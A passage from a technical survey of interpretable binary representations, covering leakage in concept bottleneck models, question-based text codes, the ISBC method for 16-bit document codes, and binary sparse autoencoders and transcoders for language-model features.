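Rounding may not prevent leakage under a wider definition of the term. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any information from outside the set of concepts as leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that hard values also leak, though less than soft ones. Hard values can leak information through errors. For example, in a collection of horse and cow images, a bit for "striped" should always be 0. If it is wrongly 1 for some horses standing behind fences, but never for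 cows, the second model can learn that a 1 means "horse".

Hard values can also leak information in combination. If a code has three questions that mean almost the same thing, their classifiers may switch to yes at slightly different points. Going by their names, the three bits should always agree, but the number of 1s shows roughly how strongly the text fits, which recovers part of the soft value that rounding removed. This can happen in many places in a code with thousands of questions, all computed from one embedding.

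*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports two tests of leakage. In the first, the researchers trained models on shuffled concept labels, so the concepts no longer meant anything. A model with hard values then classified images at or near chance, while one with continuous values was almost as accurate as with the true labels. This is strong evidence that continuous values leak, but weaker evidence that hard values don't. With shuffled labels, the best prediction for every image is the concept's prevalence. If that is below 50%, the prediction rounds to 0 for every image, and a constant bit can't leak. Bits trained on true labels vary between images, so they could still leak through their mistakes.

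The second test gives the models the true concept values for the test images. A model that relies on leaked information should get worse, because the true values don't contain it. The hard model improved, while the continuous one became much less accurate. So the hard model had lost more accuracy to mistakes in its concept values than it had gained from any information they leaked.

Question-based text codes have an advantage here. Their classifiers are trained only to imitate the language model's answers, with the embedding fixed, so training never rewards a bit for carrying hidden information that helps search. Benara and colleagues' brain experiment allows a comparison similar to the second test. The average correlation was 0.114 with the language model's own answers, 0.111 with the small model's yes/no imitations, and 0.113 with the small model's probabilities. The yes/no result gives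 no sign that the imitation errors helped. For one participant, the probabilities did better than the original answers (0.142 against 0.136), which could be due to leakage or to the probabilities showing when an answer was uncertain.

For search, a direct test would be to have people answer the questions for a sample of queries and documents, then rerun the search with their answers. If the results became worse, the original bits carried useful information that their names don't describe.

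### Distinctions nobody asked about

Even accurate answers with no leakage can leave out what a user needs. In the swimming pool example, suppose a third document reads, "The city council voted to keep the swimming pool open, at a cost of $2 million a year." It gets the code 1110, as does the document about closing the pool. All four answers are right, but none of the questions covers what the council decided. Adding "Does it report a closure?" would separate these two documents, but it would not separate two documents that differ only in the name of the city.

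This problem is more systematic when the questions are written automatically. CQG-MBQA's questions are chosen to separate one cluster from others, so they aren't chosen to capture differences within a cluster. The clusters come from an ordinary embedding, so a distinction that the embedding represents poorly is unlikely to produce a question. Smaller clusters help capture differences that larger clusters would hide, but they do little for distinctions that the embedding represents poorly.

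Retrieval scores on separate collections suggest how much this matters. With 13,914 questions, Oda and colleagues' code scored 69.7 on MS MARCO, slightly above BM25's 68.4. On SciFact, where the task is to find research abstracts relevant to a scientific claim, it scored only 25.4, against BM25's 68.7. Such claims often depend on one gene, drug or measurement, which keyword matching can find even if nobody planned for it. Asking about the right subject helps. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, QIME's classifiers scored 15.7 with medical questions, while CQG-MBQA scored 9.7 with general ones, though the two systems also use different embeddings.

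Named bits let users choose the relevant ones by reading the questions. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 25 questions for each of four collections of short texts and then select, from all 100, those relevant to each collection. GPT-4 kept about 26 per collection on average, and a score for how clearly the codes separated the known categories doubled from 0.095 to 0.191. Selection can only remove distinctions, so to supply missing ones, the researchers combined 2,000 questions with BM25 in a small search test. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The questions alone scored 0.45, BM25 alone 0.77, and the two together 0.80.

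## Reading short text codes bit by bit and in combination

Codes made of questions need thousands of bits, more than anyone can keep in mind. Another approach is to train a code so short that a person can examine every bit afterwards. Here are 16-bit codes for four discussion posts, from the *NASH* paper by Shen and colleagues:

| Post | Topic | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Kingman for the hall of fame | Baseball | 0010110100000110 |
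| Time of game | Baseball | 0010100100000111 |
| Building a UV flashlight | Electronics | 0010001000101011 |
| How to drive an array of LEDs | Electronics | 0010001000101001 |

The whole codes clearly reflect the topics. The first two codes differ in two positions and the last two in one, while the first and third differ in eight. Single bits are harder to interpret. Six of them (the 5th, 7th, 8th, 11th, 13th and 14th from the left) separate baseball from electronics perfectly, both here and in four more posts listed in the paper. That isn't enough to label any of the six "baseball" or "electronics", because when posts on the same topic have nearly the same code, even an arbitrary bit has a good chance of separating two given topics. The collection also has 18 other topics, which these posts don't cover.

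Iacus and Qi published a much more detailed attempt to read short text codes in November 2026. Their method, ISBC (Interpretable Sparse Binary Coding), is meant for comparing groups of documents rather than search. They look for meaning in single bits, in conjunctions (the documents for which several chosen bits are all 1, whatever the other bits are) and in profiles (the values of all 16 bits).

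### How ISBC learns its bits

ISBC starts from an ordinary embedding **x**, in the main experiments 1,024 numbers from a language model that stays fixed. A small network with one hidden layer turns it into 16 probabilities,

**p** = σ((**Wh** + **a**) / 0.5),

where **h** is the hidden layer's output, **W** and **a** are learned numbers, and σ is the logistic function. During training, each bit is 1 with its own probability. Afterwards, it is 1 whenever the probability is above 0.5. A decoder rebuilds the embedding as

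**x̂** = **b** + B₁**w**₁ + B₂**w**₂ + … + B₁₆**w**₁₆.

The decoder starts from a fixed list of numbers **b** and adds another fixed list for each bit that is 1, so a given bit always changes the rebuilt embedding in the same way. The conditions that turn the bit on can vary much more, because the hidden layer lets the bit depend on the whole embedding in complicated ways.

Training minimizes a sum of five terms:

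L = L(reconstruction) + λL(activity) + L(balance) + 0.05 L(decorrelation) + 0.1 L(entropy).

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | mean of (**x̂** − **x**)² / s | Keep information about the text |
| Activity | mean over texts of (p̄ᵢ − 0.375)² | Turn on about 6 of 16 bits per text |
| Balance | mean over bits of (p̄ₖ − 0.375)² | Turn each bit on for about 37.5% of texts |
| Decorrelation | Σₖ≠ₗ Cₖₗ² / 16² | Discourage bits that repeat each other |
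| Entropy | mean of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | Push probabilities towards 0 or 1 |

Here s is the average variance of the embeddings' coordinates, p̄ᵢ is the average probability across the bits of text *i*, p̄ₖ is the average probability of bit *k* across texts, and C holds the covariances between bits. The weight λ grows during training if the number of active bits is too far from six.

Iacus and Qi warn that these penalties guarantee neither independence nor interpretability. The activity term works against independence, because when roughly six bits have to be on, turning one on makes the others slightly less likely to be on. If the bits were independent, the number of 1s per text would have a standard deviation of about 1.9, but in the trained code it is 1.03.

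### A bit that picks out football

The main test uses AG News, a collection of 127,600 short news items divided equally among world news, sports, business, and science and technology. ISBC was trained without these category labels. To find out what a single bit does, Iacus and Qi looked for pairs of profiles that differ in exactly one bit and contain at least 100 items each. Of the 224 such pairs, they chose the one whose smaller profile contained the most items, without looking at labels or texts. The two profiles in this pair differ in bit 08.

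| | Bit 08 is 0 | Bit 08 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| News items | 1,050 | 1,224 |
| Filed under sports | 97.43% | 98.69% |
| Mention a touchdown or quarterback | 1.62% | 45.75% |
| Mention a home run or inning | 23.90% | 1.47% |

The researchers read 12 random items from each group, noticed that one group was mostly about American football, and then counted the two football terms in both complete groups. Choosing the words after reading the samples favors a large contrast, but a gap of 44 percentage points is far too big to dismiss for that reason. The phi correlation between the bit and a mention of either term is about 0.51. The correlation with football as a topic would probably be higher, since many football stories use neither term.

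However, bit 08 doesn't mean "American football" in the rest of the collection. It is 1 for more than half of all world news, or at least 15,950 items, and for less than half of sports news. The six bits that are on in both profiles tend to be on together in sports stories, while bit 08 belongs to a group associated with world news. In this sports context, turning bit 08 on moves the rebuilt embedding towards football. In other contexts, it may have an effect that people would describe quite differently, just as a bit in one of the three-bit codings in the discussion of XOR meant "animal" outdoors and "close-up" indoors.

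A broader name may cover both football and world news. One could look for it in the other pairs of profiles that differ only in bit 08, but Iacus and Qi describe only this pair.

The researchers did make such a comparison for a separate code trained on tweets to airlines. Each collection has its own code, so bit numbers don't correspond across collections. In one pair of profiles, almost entirely about United, 46.5% of tweets were negative with bit 14 off and 81.4% with it on. The researchers chose this example after looking at the sentiment labels, but the negative share was higher with the bit on in all six pairs that were large enough, by 10 to 35 percentage points. This is better evidence that a single bit has a consistent association, though not a strict meaning, since many tweets were negative with the bit off.

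Iacus and Qi also examined two single bits in AG News codes built on other embeddings, reading 30 random items for each bit where it was 1. One bit selected informal commentary on many subjects, and words such as "maybe" and "really" were more common when it was on, so it might reflect style rather than topic. The other selected items about a tennis player reaching a semifinal, astronaut candidates experiencing zero gravity, and a phone with a hard drive. Iacus and Qi don't claim that either bit has a single meaning, and I see no obvious name for the second.

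### What conjunctions add

Two bits can each select a mixture of texts but together select a simple group. The clearest example comes from 5,802 tweets about five news events: the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the unrest in Ferguson, the Germanwings plane crash, a shooting in Ottawa and a hostage siege in Sydney.

| Bits that are 1 | Charlie Hebdo | Ferguson | Germanwings | Ottawa | Sydney |
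|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 269 | 1,142 | 7 | 40 | 1,215 |
| Only bit 05 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 848 | 1 |
| Only bit 11 | 312 | 1 | 462 | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 1,476 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bit 05 selects tweets about Charlie Hebdo and Ottawa, and bit 11 selects tweets about Charlie Hebdo and Germanwings. The tweets selected by both bits are all about Charlie Hebdo. The combination misses 603 Charlie Hebdo tweets, so its phi with that event is 0.78, compared with 0.48 for bit 05 alone and 0.72 for bit 11 alone.

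Bit 11 may even have a name of its own, "an event in France". The Germanwings plane crashed in the French Alps, so this name fits 2,250 of the 2,258 tweets for which the bit is 1, and phi rises to 0.90. But there are only 15 ways to divide five events into two groups, and people could probably find a common feature for many of them. Tweets about another event in France, and about a plane crash elsewhere, would be a better test of the name.

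Within the conjunction, a third bit, bit 02, separates reactions from reports. When it is off, 16.1% of the tweets mention police, compared with 0.4% when it is on. Tweets with the bit on more often mention cartoons, freedom and solidarity. So a few bits can describe both an event and what people wrote about it, as long as someone reads them in the right order.

In AG News, the researchers divided the 16 bits into three groups that tend to be on together, again without using labels, and examined the items for which every bit in a group was 1. In one group, all five bits are 1 for 2,432 items, mostly about technology. If the bits were independent, there would be about 950 such items. The 2,432 items include 147 business stories, such as one about IBM making image sensors for Kodak. They also include a story about an auction of internet patents, though the editors had filed that story under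 science and technology.

Another conjunction of five bits selects 1,568 items, mostly world news. Its 22 business stories include one about donors who wanted clarity on Palestinian finances, and its four sports stories include one about police warnings before a match between Manchester United and Arsenal. Iacus and Qi take these cases as evidence that conjunctions group stories with shared content across editorial categories.

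The examples make sense, but they don't show that different bits stand for different parts of the content. These conjunctions mostly follow the editors' categories. Business news makes up a quarter of the collection, but only 6% of the technology group and 1.4% of the world group. Any imperfect detector of technology news would also accept some business stories, and stories about IBM would be among the most likely. Showing that meanings combine would require one bit for "technology" and another for "commerce", each of which also detects its topic without the other.

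Ordinary clustering produces groups that match the editors' categories better than conjunctions of bits do. Iacus and Qi divided the same embeddings into 32, 64 or 256 clusters. On average, the most common category made up 87% to 89% of a cluster, compared with 55% to 63% of a three-bit conjunction in the same range of sizes. But one document can belong to several conjunctions, which is useful when a story has two subjects.

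### Whether whole profiles are easier to read

A profile specifies the value of every bit, so it can describe a group more precisely than a single bit or a conjunction can. But AG News has 12,174 profiles, and 4,445 of them contain only one item. Covering half of the collection takes 422 profiles, and naming those would be far more work than naming 16 bits.

Similar texts also usually get different profiles. Only 31.7% of sampled items had the same profile as their nearest neighbour in the original embeddings, though this is much higher than the 0.15% expected for two random items.

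When Iacus and Qi trained a code on 111,000 texts from nine sources, nine of the ten most common profiles each came almost entirely from one source. The exception, a sports profile, contained 500 news items, 151 posts from baseball or hockey discussion groups, and smaller numbers of tweets and comments. This profile is easy to name, but it covers only 785 texts.

The researchers also used two measures to compare the codes for eleven collections with labels that people had assigned to the texts. Adjusted mutual information measures how closely grouping the texts by profile matches grouping them by label. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Balanced accuracy measures how well a simple classifier predicts the label from all 16 bits.

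| Texts and label | Agreement with profiles | Balanced accuracy | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets, airline | 0.51 | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Airline tweets, sentiment | 0.06 | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Tweets on five events, event | 0.55 | 98.8% | 20.0% |
| Tweets on five events, rumor or not | 0.07 | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| News titles, source collection | 0.02 | 89.3% | 50.0% |

Profiles match the names of airlines and events much better than sentiment or rumors. In the largest airline profile, 99.8% of the tweets are about Delta, but 28% are negative, 38% neutral and 35% positive. The last row shows that bits can predict a label well even if the profiles hardly match it, because the classifier can combine hundreds of profiles into one class.

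### What the code leaves out

The 16-bit code explains 16.0% of the variance in the AG News embeddings, compared with 24.5% for 16 principal components stored as real numbers. Doubling the code to 32 bits raises its share to 21.4%, while 32 components explain 35.9%. Two texts with the same code can therefore still differ a lot in ways the bits don't capture.

However, the codes retain much of the topic information. A classifier identifies the news category with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% from the bits and 91.1% from the original embeddings. Iacus and Qi removed the training terms one at a time and trained from three random starts to find out what each term contributes.

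| Term removed | Main effect | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6% |
| Reconstruction | Average correlation between bits rises from 0.120 to 0.434 | 81.0% |
| Activity | Average distance from six active bits rises from 0.75 to 1.32 | 85.6% |
| Balance | Six bits are always 1 and ten are always 0 | 25.0% |
| Decorrelation | Average correlation rises from 0.120 to 0.128 | 85.8% |
| Entropy | Probabilities stay farther from 0 and 1 | 85.0% |

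The result for balance shows why the activity term isn't enough. If the same six bits are on for every text, the code meets the activity target exactly but carries no information about any text.

Without reconstruction, the average entropy of the single bits changes by only about 1%, but the bits repeat each other so much that the code carries only as much information as 47 equally common profiles would, down from about 2,500. Checking only how often each bit is on would miss this redundancy.

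The decorrelation term makes little difference, and the change in the table is no larger than the variation between runs. One reason may be the term's small weight. At correlations around 0.12, it adds less than 0.001 to the loss, while reconstruction adds about 0.85. Training also used only eight news items at a time. Over eight items, two unrelated bits typically have a correlation of almost 0.4 by chance, so the term mostly responds to noise.

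None of these measures shows whether people find the bits easier or harder to read. For example, a version without decorrelation might be as readable as the full one.

### Retraining and new documents

The bits change considerably when training starts from different random numbers. Iacus and Qi matched each bit from one run with a bit from another, allowing for swaps of 0 and 1, and measured how much information the matched bits share. The average was between 0.163 and 0.173, on a scale where 1 means each bit determines the other. For bits that equal 1 as often as these do, that corresponds to a phi coefficient of about 0.45, or agreement on roughly three quarters of texts, compared with 53% for unrelated bits.

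Topic accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between these runs, so a second code can be about as accurate with quite different bits. A name given to a bit in one run therefore generally won't apply in the next. Profiles have the same problem, with an adjusted mutual information of about 0.35 between runs.

Keeping the trained network fixed works much better. When the researchers applied the network trained on nine sources to 6,000 unseen texts, 94.6% of the texts received a profile that had already occurred. They also checked two contrasts found in the original texts, each in a context where three other bits were 1.

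| Label and bit | Original texts, bit 0 | Original texts, bit 1 | New texts, bit 0 | New texts, bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative airline tweets, bit 11 | 71.0% | 38.5% | 68.1% | 39.7% |
| Abstracts relevant to migration, bit 00 | 55.9% | 82.4% | 62.0% | 80.4% |

Both contrasts persist in the new texts, so they aren't accidents of the training texts. But "not negative" would be a poor name for bit 11, since about 40% of the new tweets with the bit on were negative. The new texts also came from the same sources as the old ones, so the contrasts might not hold for, say, emailed airline complaints.

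The test on the five-event tweets is closer to how people would name a bit. The researchers read 12 Sydney tweets with bit 07 on and 12 with it off, made two lists of words from them, and counted those words in tweets set aside for testing. Words about the incident, such as "hostage" or "police", appeared in 76.2% of tweets with the bit on and 14.1% with it off. Words about religion and the public response appeared in 6.8% with the bit on and 43.4% with it off. "Reports of the incident" is therefore a good description of bit 07 within the Sydney event, but these counts don't show whether it also fits the other four events.

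### Comparison with ITQ and HypotheSAEs

ISBC would be more impressive if other short codes were harder to read. Iacus and Qi compared several methods on AG News, but they measured only how much information the codes keep. All the representations below have 16 coordinates. They fitted a new decoder to each binary code so that a poor decoder wouldn't lower its score.

| Method | Average number of 1s | Variance explained | Balanced accuracy |
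|---|---|---|---|
| ISBC | 5.9 | 0.161 | 85.6% |
| ITQ | 8.0 | 0.172 | 84.8% |
| ITQ, only the six highest values on | 6.0 | 0.152 | 82.6% |
| HypotheSAEs, on or off | 6.0 | 0.141 | 75.4% |
| Random planes | 8.0 | 0.069 | 54.8% |
| Principal components, real numbers | – | 0.245 | 88.2% |

ISBC and ITQ perform about equally well, but ISBC needs fewer active bits, which shortens the description of a text. Nobody read ITQ's bits in the same way. One could take the largest pair of ITQ profiles that differ in one bit, read samples from both and count words. If the contrast were as clear as the one between football and baseball, that clarity would come more from the embeddings than from ISBC's training.

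HypotheSAEs instead generates hypotheses about what predicts an outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracts. As *Position* (2025) describes it, the method trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, selects features that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. A description then becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention a conflict get more readers". According to *Position*, these hypotheses outperform those from several methods without a sparse autoencoder, including asking a language model directly.

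The comparison with ISBC puts HypotheSAEs at a disadvantage because the researchers recorded only whether each feature was on, whereas HypotheSAEs normally keeps each feature's strength. Its balanced accuracy was 88.0% with strengths and 75.4% without them. A name such as "about technology" may therefore describe a feature fairly well without distinguishing a passing mention from the main subject. The researchers also gave HypotheSAEs only 16 features, whereas its designers choose the number by testing what predicts the outcome best.

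Research on sparse autoencoders has a convenient test for feature names. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how a language model uses only a feature's description to predict where the feature will be active in a text. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity. The same test would be easy to run on ISBC, with a prediction for each document instead of each word. Iacus and Qi used language models to help summarize groups of documents and checked the results by reading, but they didn't set out to name all 16 bits or score any names this way.

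### Binary codes for words

Codes for single words might be easier to interpret than codes for documents, since a word usually has fewer subjects. Mostard, Schomaker and Wiering (2021), in *Semantic Preserving Siamese Autoencoder for Binary Quantization of Word Embeddings*, turn word embeddings into binary codes. Iacus and Qi cite this work as an earlier study of what binary coordinates mean in word codes. Wang, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *24-bit Languages*, compress a language model's representations of words in context to 24 bits. They describe these codes as more interpretable and report that they keep the information needed for most of their language-analysis tasks, but those results don't show what any individual bit means.

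*Near-lossless Binarization of Word Embeddings* (2018) plots 512-bit word codes as rows of red (1) and white (0). For each of "queen", "automobile", "jupiter" and "man", it stacks the codes of the 50 most similar words. Vertical stripes appear at bits where most of these words have the same value, especially for "automobile". The codes of the 50 least similar words show no such stripes.

The stripes show that similar words share bits, as they should in a code that preserves similarity, but not which other words have the same bits on. A bit that is 1 for nearly every word close to "automobile" might mean "vehicle", but it might also be 1 for words for fruit and musical instruments.

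## Binary features inside language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each list has 2,048 numbers. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation, known as superposition, is that the model represents more features than the list has numbers, so the features share them. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate the features. Some researchers also restrict every feature to 0 or 1, which gives each token a binary code.

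### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like the network in semantic hashing, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, but its middle layer is much wider than its input. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

**f** = σ(**W**₁**x** + **b**₁) and **x̂** = **W**₂**f** + **b**₂.

**x** is the list of numbers for one token, **f** holds the strength of every feature, and **x̂** is the rebuilt list. The function σ typically turns negative values into zeros. Each feature has a fixed column of numbers in **W**₂. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's strength and adds the results to **b**₂. In a made-up example, the decoder rebuilds the list for the token "Paris" by adding 2.1 times the "capital city" column and 1.4 times the "France" column to **b**₂, with every other feature at zero.

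A middle layer this wide could simply copy its input, so training also has to keep most features at zero. *Latent Terms* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to the embeddings of search systems, gives a common version of the training goal:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁,

where the second term adds up the strengths. Another method, top-k, keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. As *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out, *N* examples then have at most *N* × *k* active features between them. With 32,768 features and a *k* of 32, the average feature is active on at most 0.1% of tokens. It can therefore match something as rare as a single word, which the limit on phi rules out for a balanced bit.

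A transcoder has the same parts, but it takes the input of one block of the language model and predicts that block's output, so its features describe what the block computes. A skip transcoder, introduced in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the features account for what a linear formula can't.

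### How language models score the descriptions

Researchers use language models to describe features because nobody can read 100,000 of them by hand. Paulo and colleagues recorded when each feature was active over 10 million tokens. For each feature, they gave 40 short passages in which it was active to Llama 3.1 and prompted the model to describe the feature. The passages were sampled evenly from the feature's weakest to its strongest activations. To test the description, they gave the same model 50 new passages in which the feature was active and 50 in which it was not. In the detection test, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing test, it predicts whether the feature is active on the highlighted tokens.

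The table shows the share of correct answers in the fuzzing test, where guessing would give 50%. The loss increase measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the rebuilt numbers replace the original ones.

| Language model | Fuzzing, sparse autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Loss increase, sparse autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
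| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

These tests make descriptions of rare features look more accurate than they are. Half of the test passages contain the feature, compared with perhaps 1% of passages in ordinary text. Suppose a judge who relies on the description finds 90% of the passages with the feature and wrongly picks 10% of the others. Then 90% of the judge's picks are right in the test, but only 8% would be right in ordinary text.

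### Why some researchers want only 0 and 1

A feature's description tends to fit its strong activations better than its weak ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a skip transcoder feature whose stronger activations, about 70% of its range, occur inside the documentation of Python code, while its weakest occur in many kinds of text unrelated to code. A name based only on the top examples would be clear but wrong for much of the text in which the feature is active.

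A feature's exact strength may also carry hidden information, as soft values do in concept bottleneck models. In both cases, rounding to 0 or 1 is meant to remove that information.

Rounding can also remove information people would want to keep. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most connections set to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they isolated the few units the model needed, then restricted each unit to two values. The models could often, but not always, still do the tasks. A single bit can't represent what some of the units tracked. One unit had three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of other units increased steadily through the text, which made the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

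The experiments with language models suggest that restricting features to binary values isn't enough to give each bit a distinct, interpretable meaning. Some writers nevertheless treat such meaning as part of the definition of a binary code. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, describes each bit of an autoencoder's binary code as representing one interpretable property, such as whether a person wears glasses.

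### An early version: codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built all-or-nothing features into the language model itself. At chosen points in the network, they replaced the model's list of numbers with the sum of the *k* most similar vectors from a learned collection, the codebook. Each vector is either in the sum at full strength or absent, so its strength carries no extra information. They then trained the whole model further to work within these restrictions.

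Their clearest test used an artificial language of two-digit numbers, in which only ten numbers can follow any given number. The model reads one digit at a time, so it has to work out which of the 100 numbers it is currently on. Some codebook vectors stood for particular numbers. When such a vector was active, the current number was the matching one 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron at the same level of coverage. Replacing the vectors in several layers with those of another number shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to what should follow that other number. This is good evidence that the model uses these vectors to represent those numbers, though the language has a known and very simple structure. With codebooks, however, only 64% of the transitions the model produced were valid, compared with 97% for the original model.

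The researchers found vectors for topics in ordinary text and switched them on while the model wrote. Switching on one football vector in each relevant part of the model raised the share of texts mentioning football from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all the other vectors in those parts with football vectors raised it to 95%. The codebook reduced this model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model less than half its size.

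The vectors were still sometimes hard to name. One that seemed to be about fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" right after it. The researchers suspect that the model stores information about a word on neighbouring words.

### Binary top-k features

Quirke and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made the features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders binary. The autoencoder version computes

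**x̂** = **W**₂ binarise(topk(**W**₁**x** + **b**₁)) + **b**₂,

where topk keeps the *k* largest values and binarise turns every positive value into 1. An active feature therefore always adds the same vector. Training uses the straight-through estimator, in a version that replaces the hard step with a smooth curve when the error signal travels back.

The researchers used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, and trained most versions on 10 billion tokens. For the smaller model, they tried several values of *k* from 16 to 128, with three random starts each. For the larger one, they did a single run with a *k* of 32. To score each version, they sampled 100 features from each of four layers and had Llama 3.1 describe and then predict them, as Paulo and colleagues had done, with passages of 256 tokens.

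They report the results as F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct yes answers, FP wrong yes answers and FN wrong no answers. With equal numbers of passages with and without the feature, a judge who always answers yes gets 0.67, so scores near that level mean little.

The outcome depends on how one averages the scores. A plain average counts every feature equally, so it describes a typical feature. An average that weights each feature by how often it is active instead describes a typical 1 in the code. Suppose nine features are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth is active on 51% and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.85, but the weighted average is 0.48.

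On the smaller model, binary skip transcoders matched or beat continuous ones in every layer and at every *k* on the plain fuzzing average. On the weighted average, they often did worse. On the larger model, the binary version came out ahead either way:

| SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain | 0.839 | 0.670 |
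| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Quirke and colleagues conclude, mainly from the smaller model, that binary features aren't worth using for most purposes. The larger model's results don't support the part of that conclusion about readability. These results come from one run, so they aren't conclusive, but they make it less certain that the disadvantage after weighting is general.

### Features that fire on half of all tokens

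The weighted scores fall because some binary features fire very often. In one layer of the smaller model, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, and the passages where it fired show no pattern that people could name. No continuous feature in that layer fired on more than 10% of tokens. A few such frequent features can make up much of the weighted average. If *k* is 32, twenty features that each fire on half of the tokens account for 10 of the 32 ones in a typical token's code, even if there are thousands of rarer features.

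The researchers suspect that when features can only be 0 or 1, these frequent features take on information that continuous features carry in their weak activations. For example, suppose a property has four equally common strengths, 0, 1, 2 and 3. One continuous feature can represent all four. Two binary features can do the same if one adds a vector of size 1 and the other adds a vector of size 2. But the first feature is then on for strengths 1 and 3, a combination that covers half of the tokens and has no natural name. Three binary features for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3" would be easy to read, but they use more of the *k* features that can be active at once. So a tight limit on active features could itself favor the unreadable pair.

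Frequent features can still be meaningful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied frequent features in continuous sparse autoencoders and linked many to specific roles, such as tracking a token's position or part of speech. A language model given only short passages with highlighted words could easily miss a pattern such as "early in the text". Some of the binary features that look unreadable may have such roles, but Quirke and colleagues didn't test for this.

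The researchers suspect, but say they can't prove, that a network's activity can never be fully divided into features with one meaning each. They see their result as support for this idea, but one method of rounding tested on two small models is a weak basis for such a broad conclusion. They connect the idea with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that the mind doesn't consist of logical atoms. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the opposing view, that sparse autoencoder features challenge this kind of holism.

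### What binary features cost and what they are good for

Binary features reconstruct the language model's activations less accurately, and the model predicts the next token less well when these reconstructions replace the original activations. Binary sparse autoencoders also collapsed almost completely with the usual training algorithm, so the researchers had to use a different one.

In a test called sparse probing, a simple classifier uses only a few features to predict labels such as a text's language or sentiment. The binary features did surprisingly well on this test. The table shows the scores for four layers of the smaller model, before and after a short extra round of training meant to preserve the language model's predictions.

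| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, extra training | Binary, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues write that binary features did worse before the extra training and better after it, but in these figures they are ahead in three of the four layers both times. As with other probes, the results give little information about any single feature.

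To test whether readable features matter more to the language model, the researchers sorted the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, a measure of readability. They divided the features into groups that fired about equally often in total and switched off one group at a time. All the groups had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions except two with very high scores, which the researchers interpreted as a link between readability and influence at the very top of the scale. Below that level, readability did not predict a feature's importance. Other researchers have used continuous features to steer models, but *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) concludes only that this works "sometimes".

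A feature's description can be inaccurate even when its score is perfect. One feature that got every test passage right is described as "the verb 'search' or its variants". It activates on words such as "searching" and "quest", but not on the "Search" in *God in Search of Man* in a list of book titles. The scoring method missed this because it picks the passages without the feature at random, and few random passages mention searching. Passages that contain "search" but don't activate the feature would be a much harder test.

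Such gaps have at least two possible causes. In a top-k code, a feature is 0 whenever *k* others respond more strongly, so a 0 doesn't necessarily mean the property is absent. A narrower feature can also activate in place of a broader one, an effect called absorption. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

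### The Binary Autoencoder

A second method is designed to prevent frequent features through its training goal. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) uses a step function that sets a bit to 1 if its input is zero or more and to 0 otherwise, with no top-k limit. In the main experiments, the code has four times as many bits as there are numbers in the language model's list, or 8,192 bits for Llama 3.2-1B.

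Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus two penalties, calculated over batches of 512 tokens:

α Σᵢ H(p̄ᵢ) + β Σᵢ≠ⱼ |Cᵢⱼ|.

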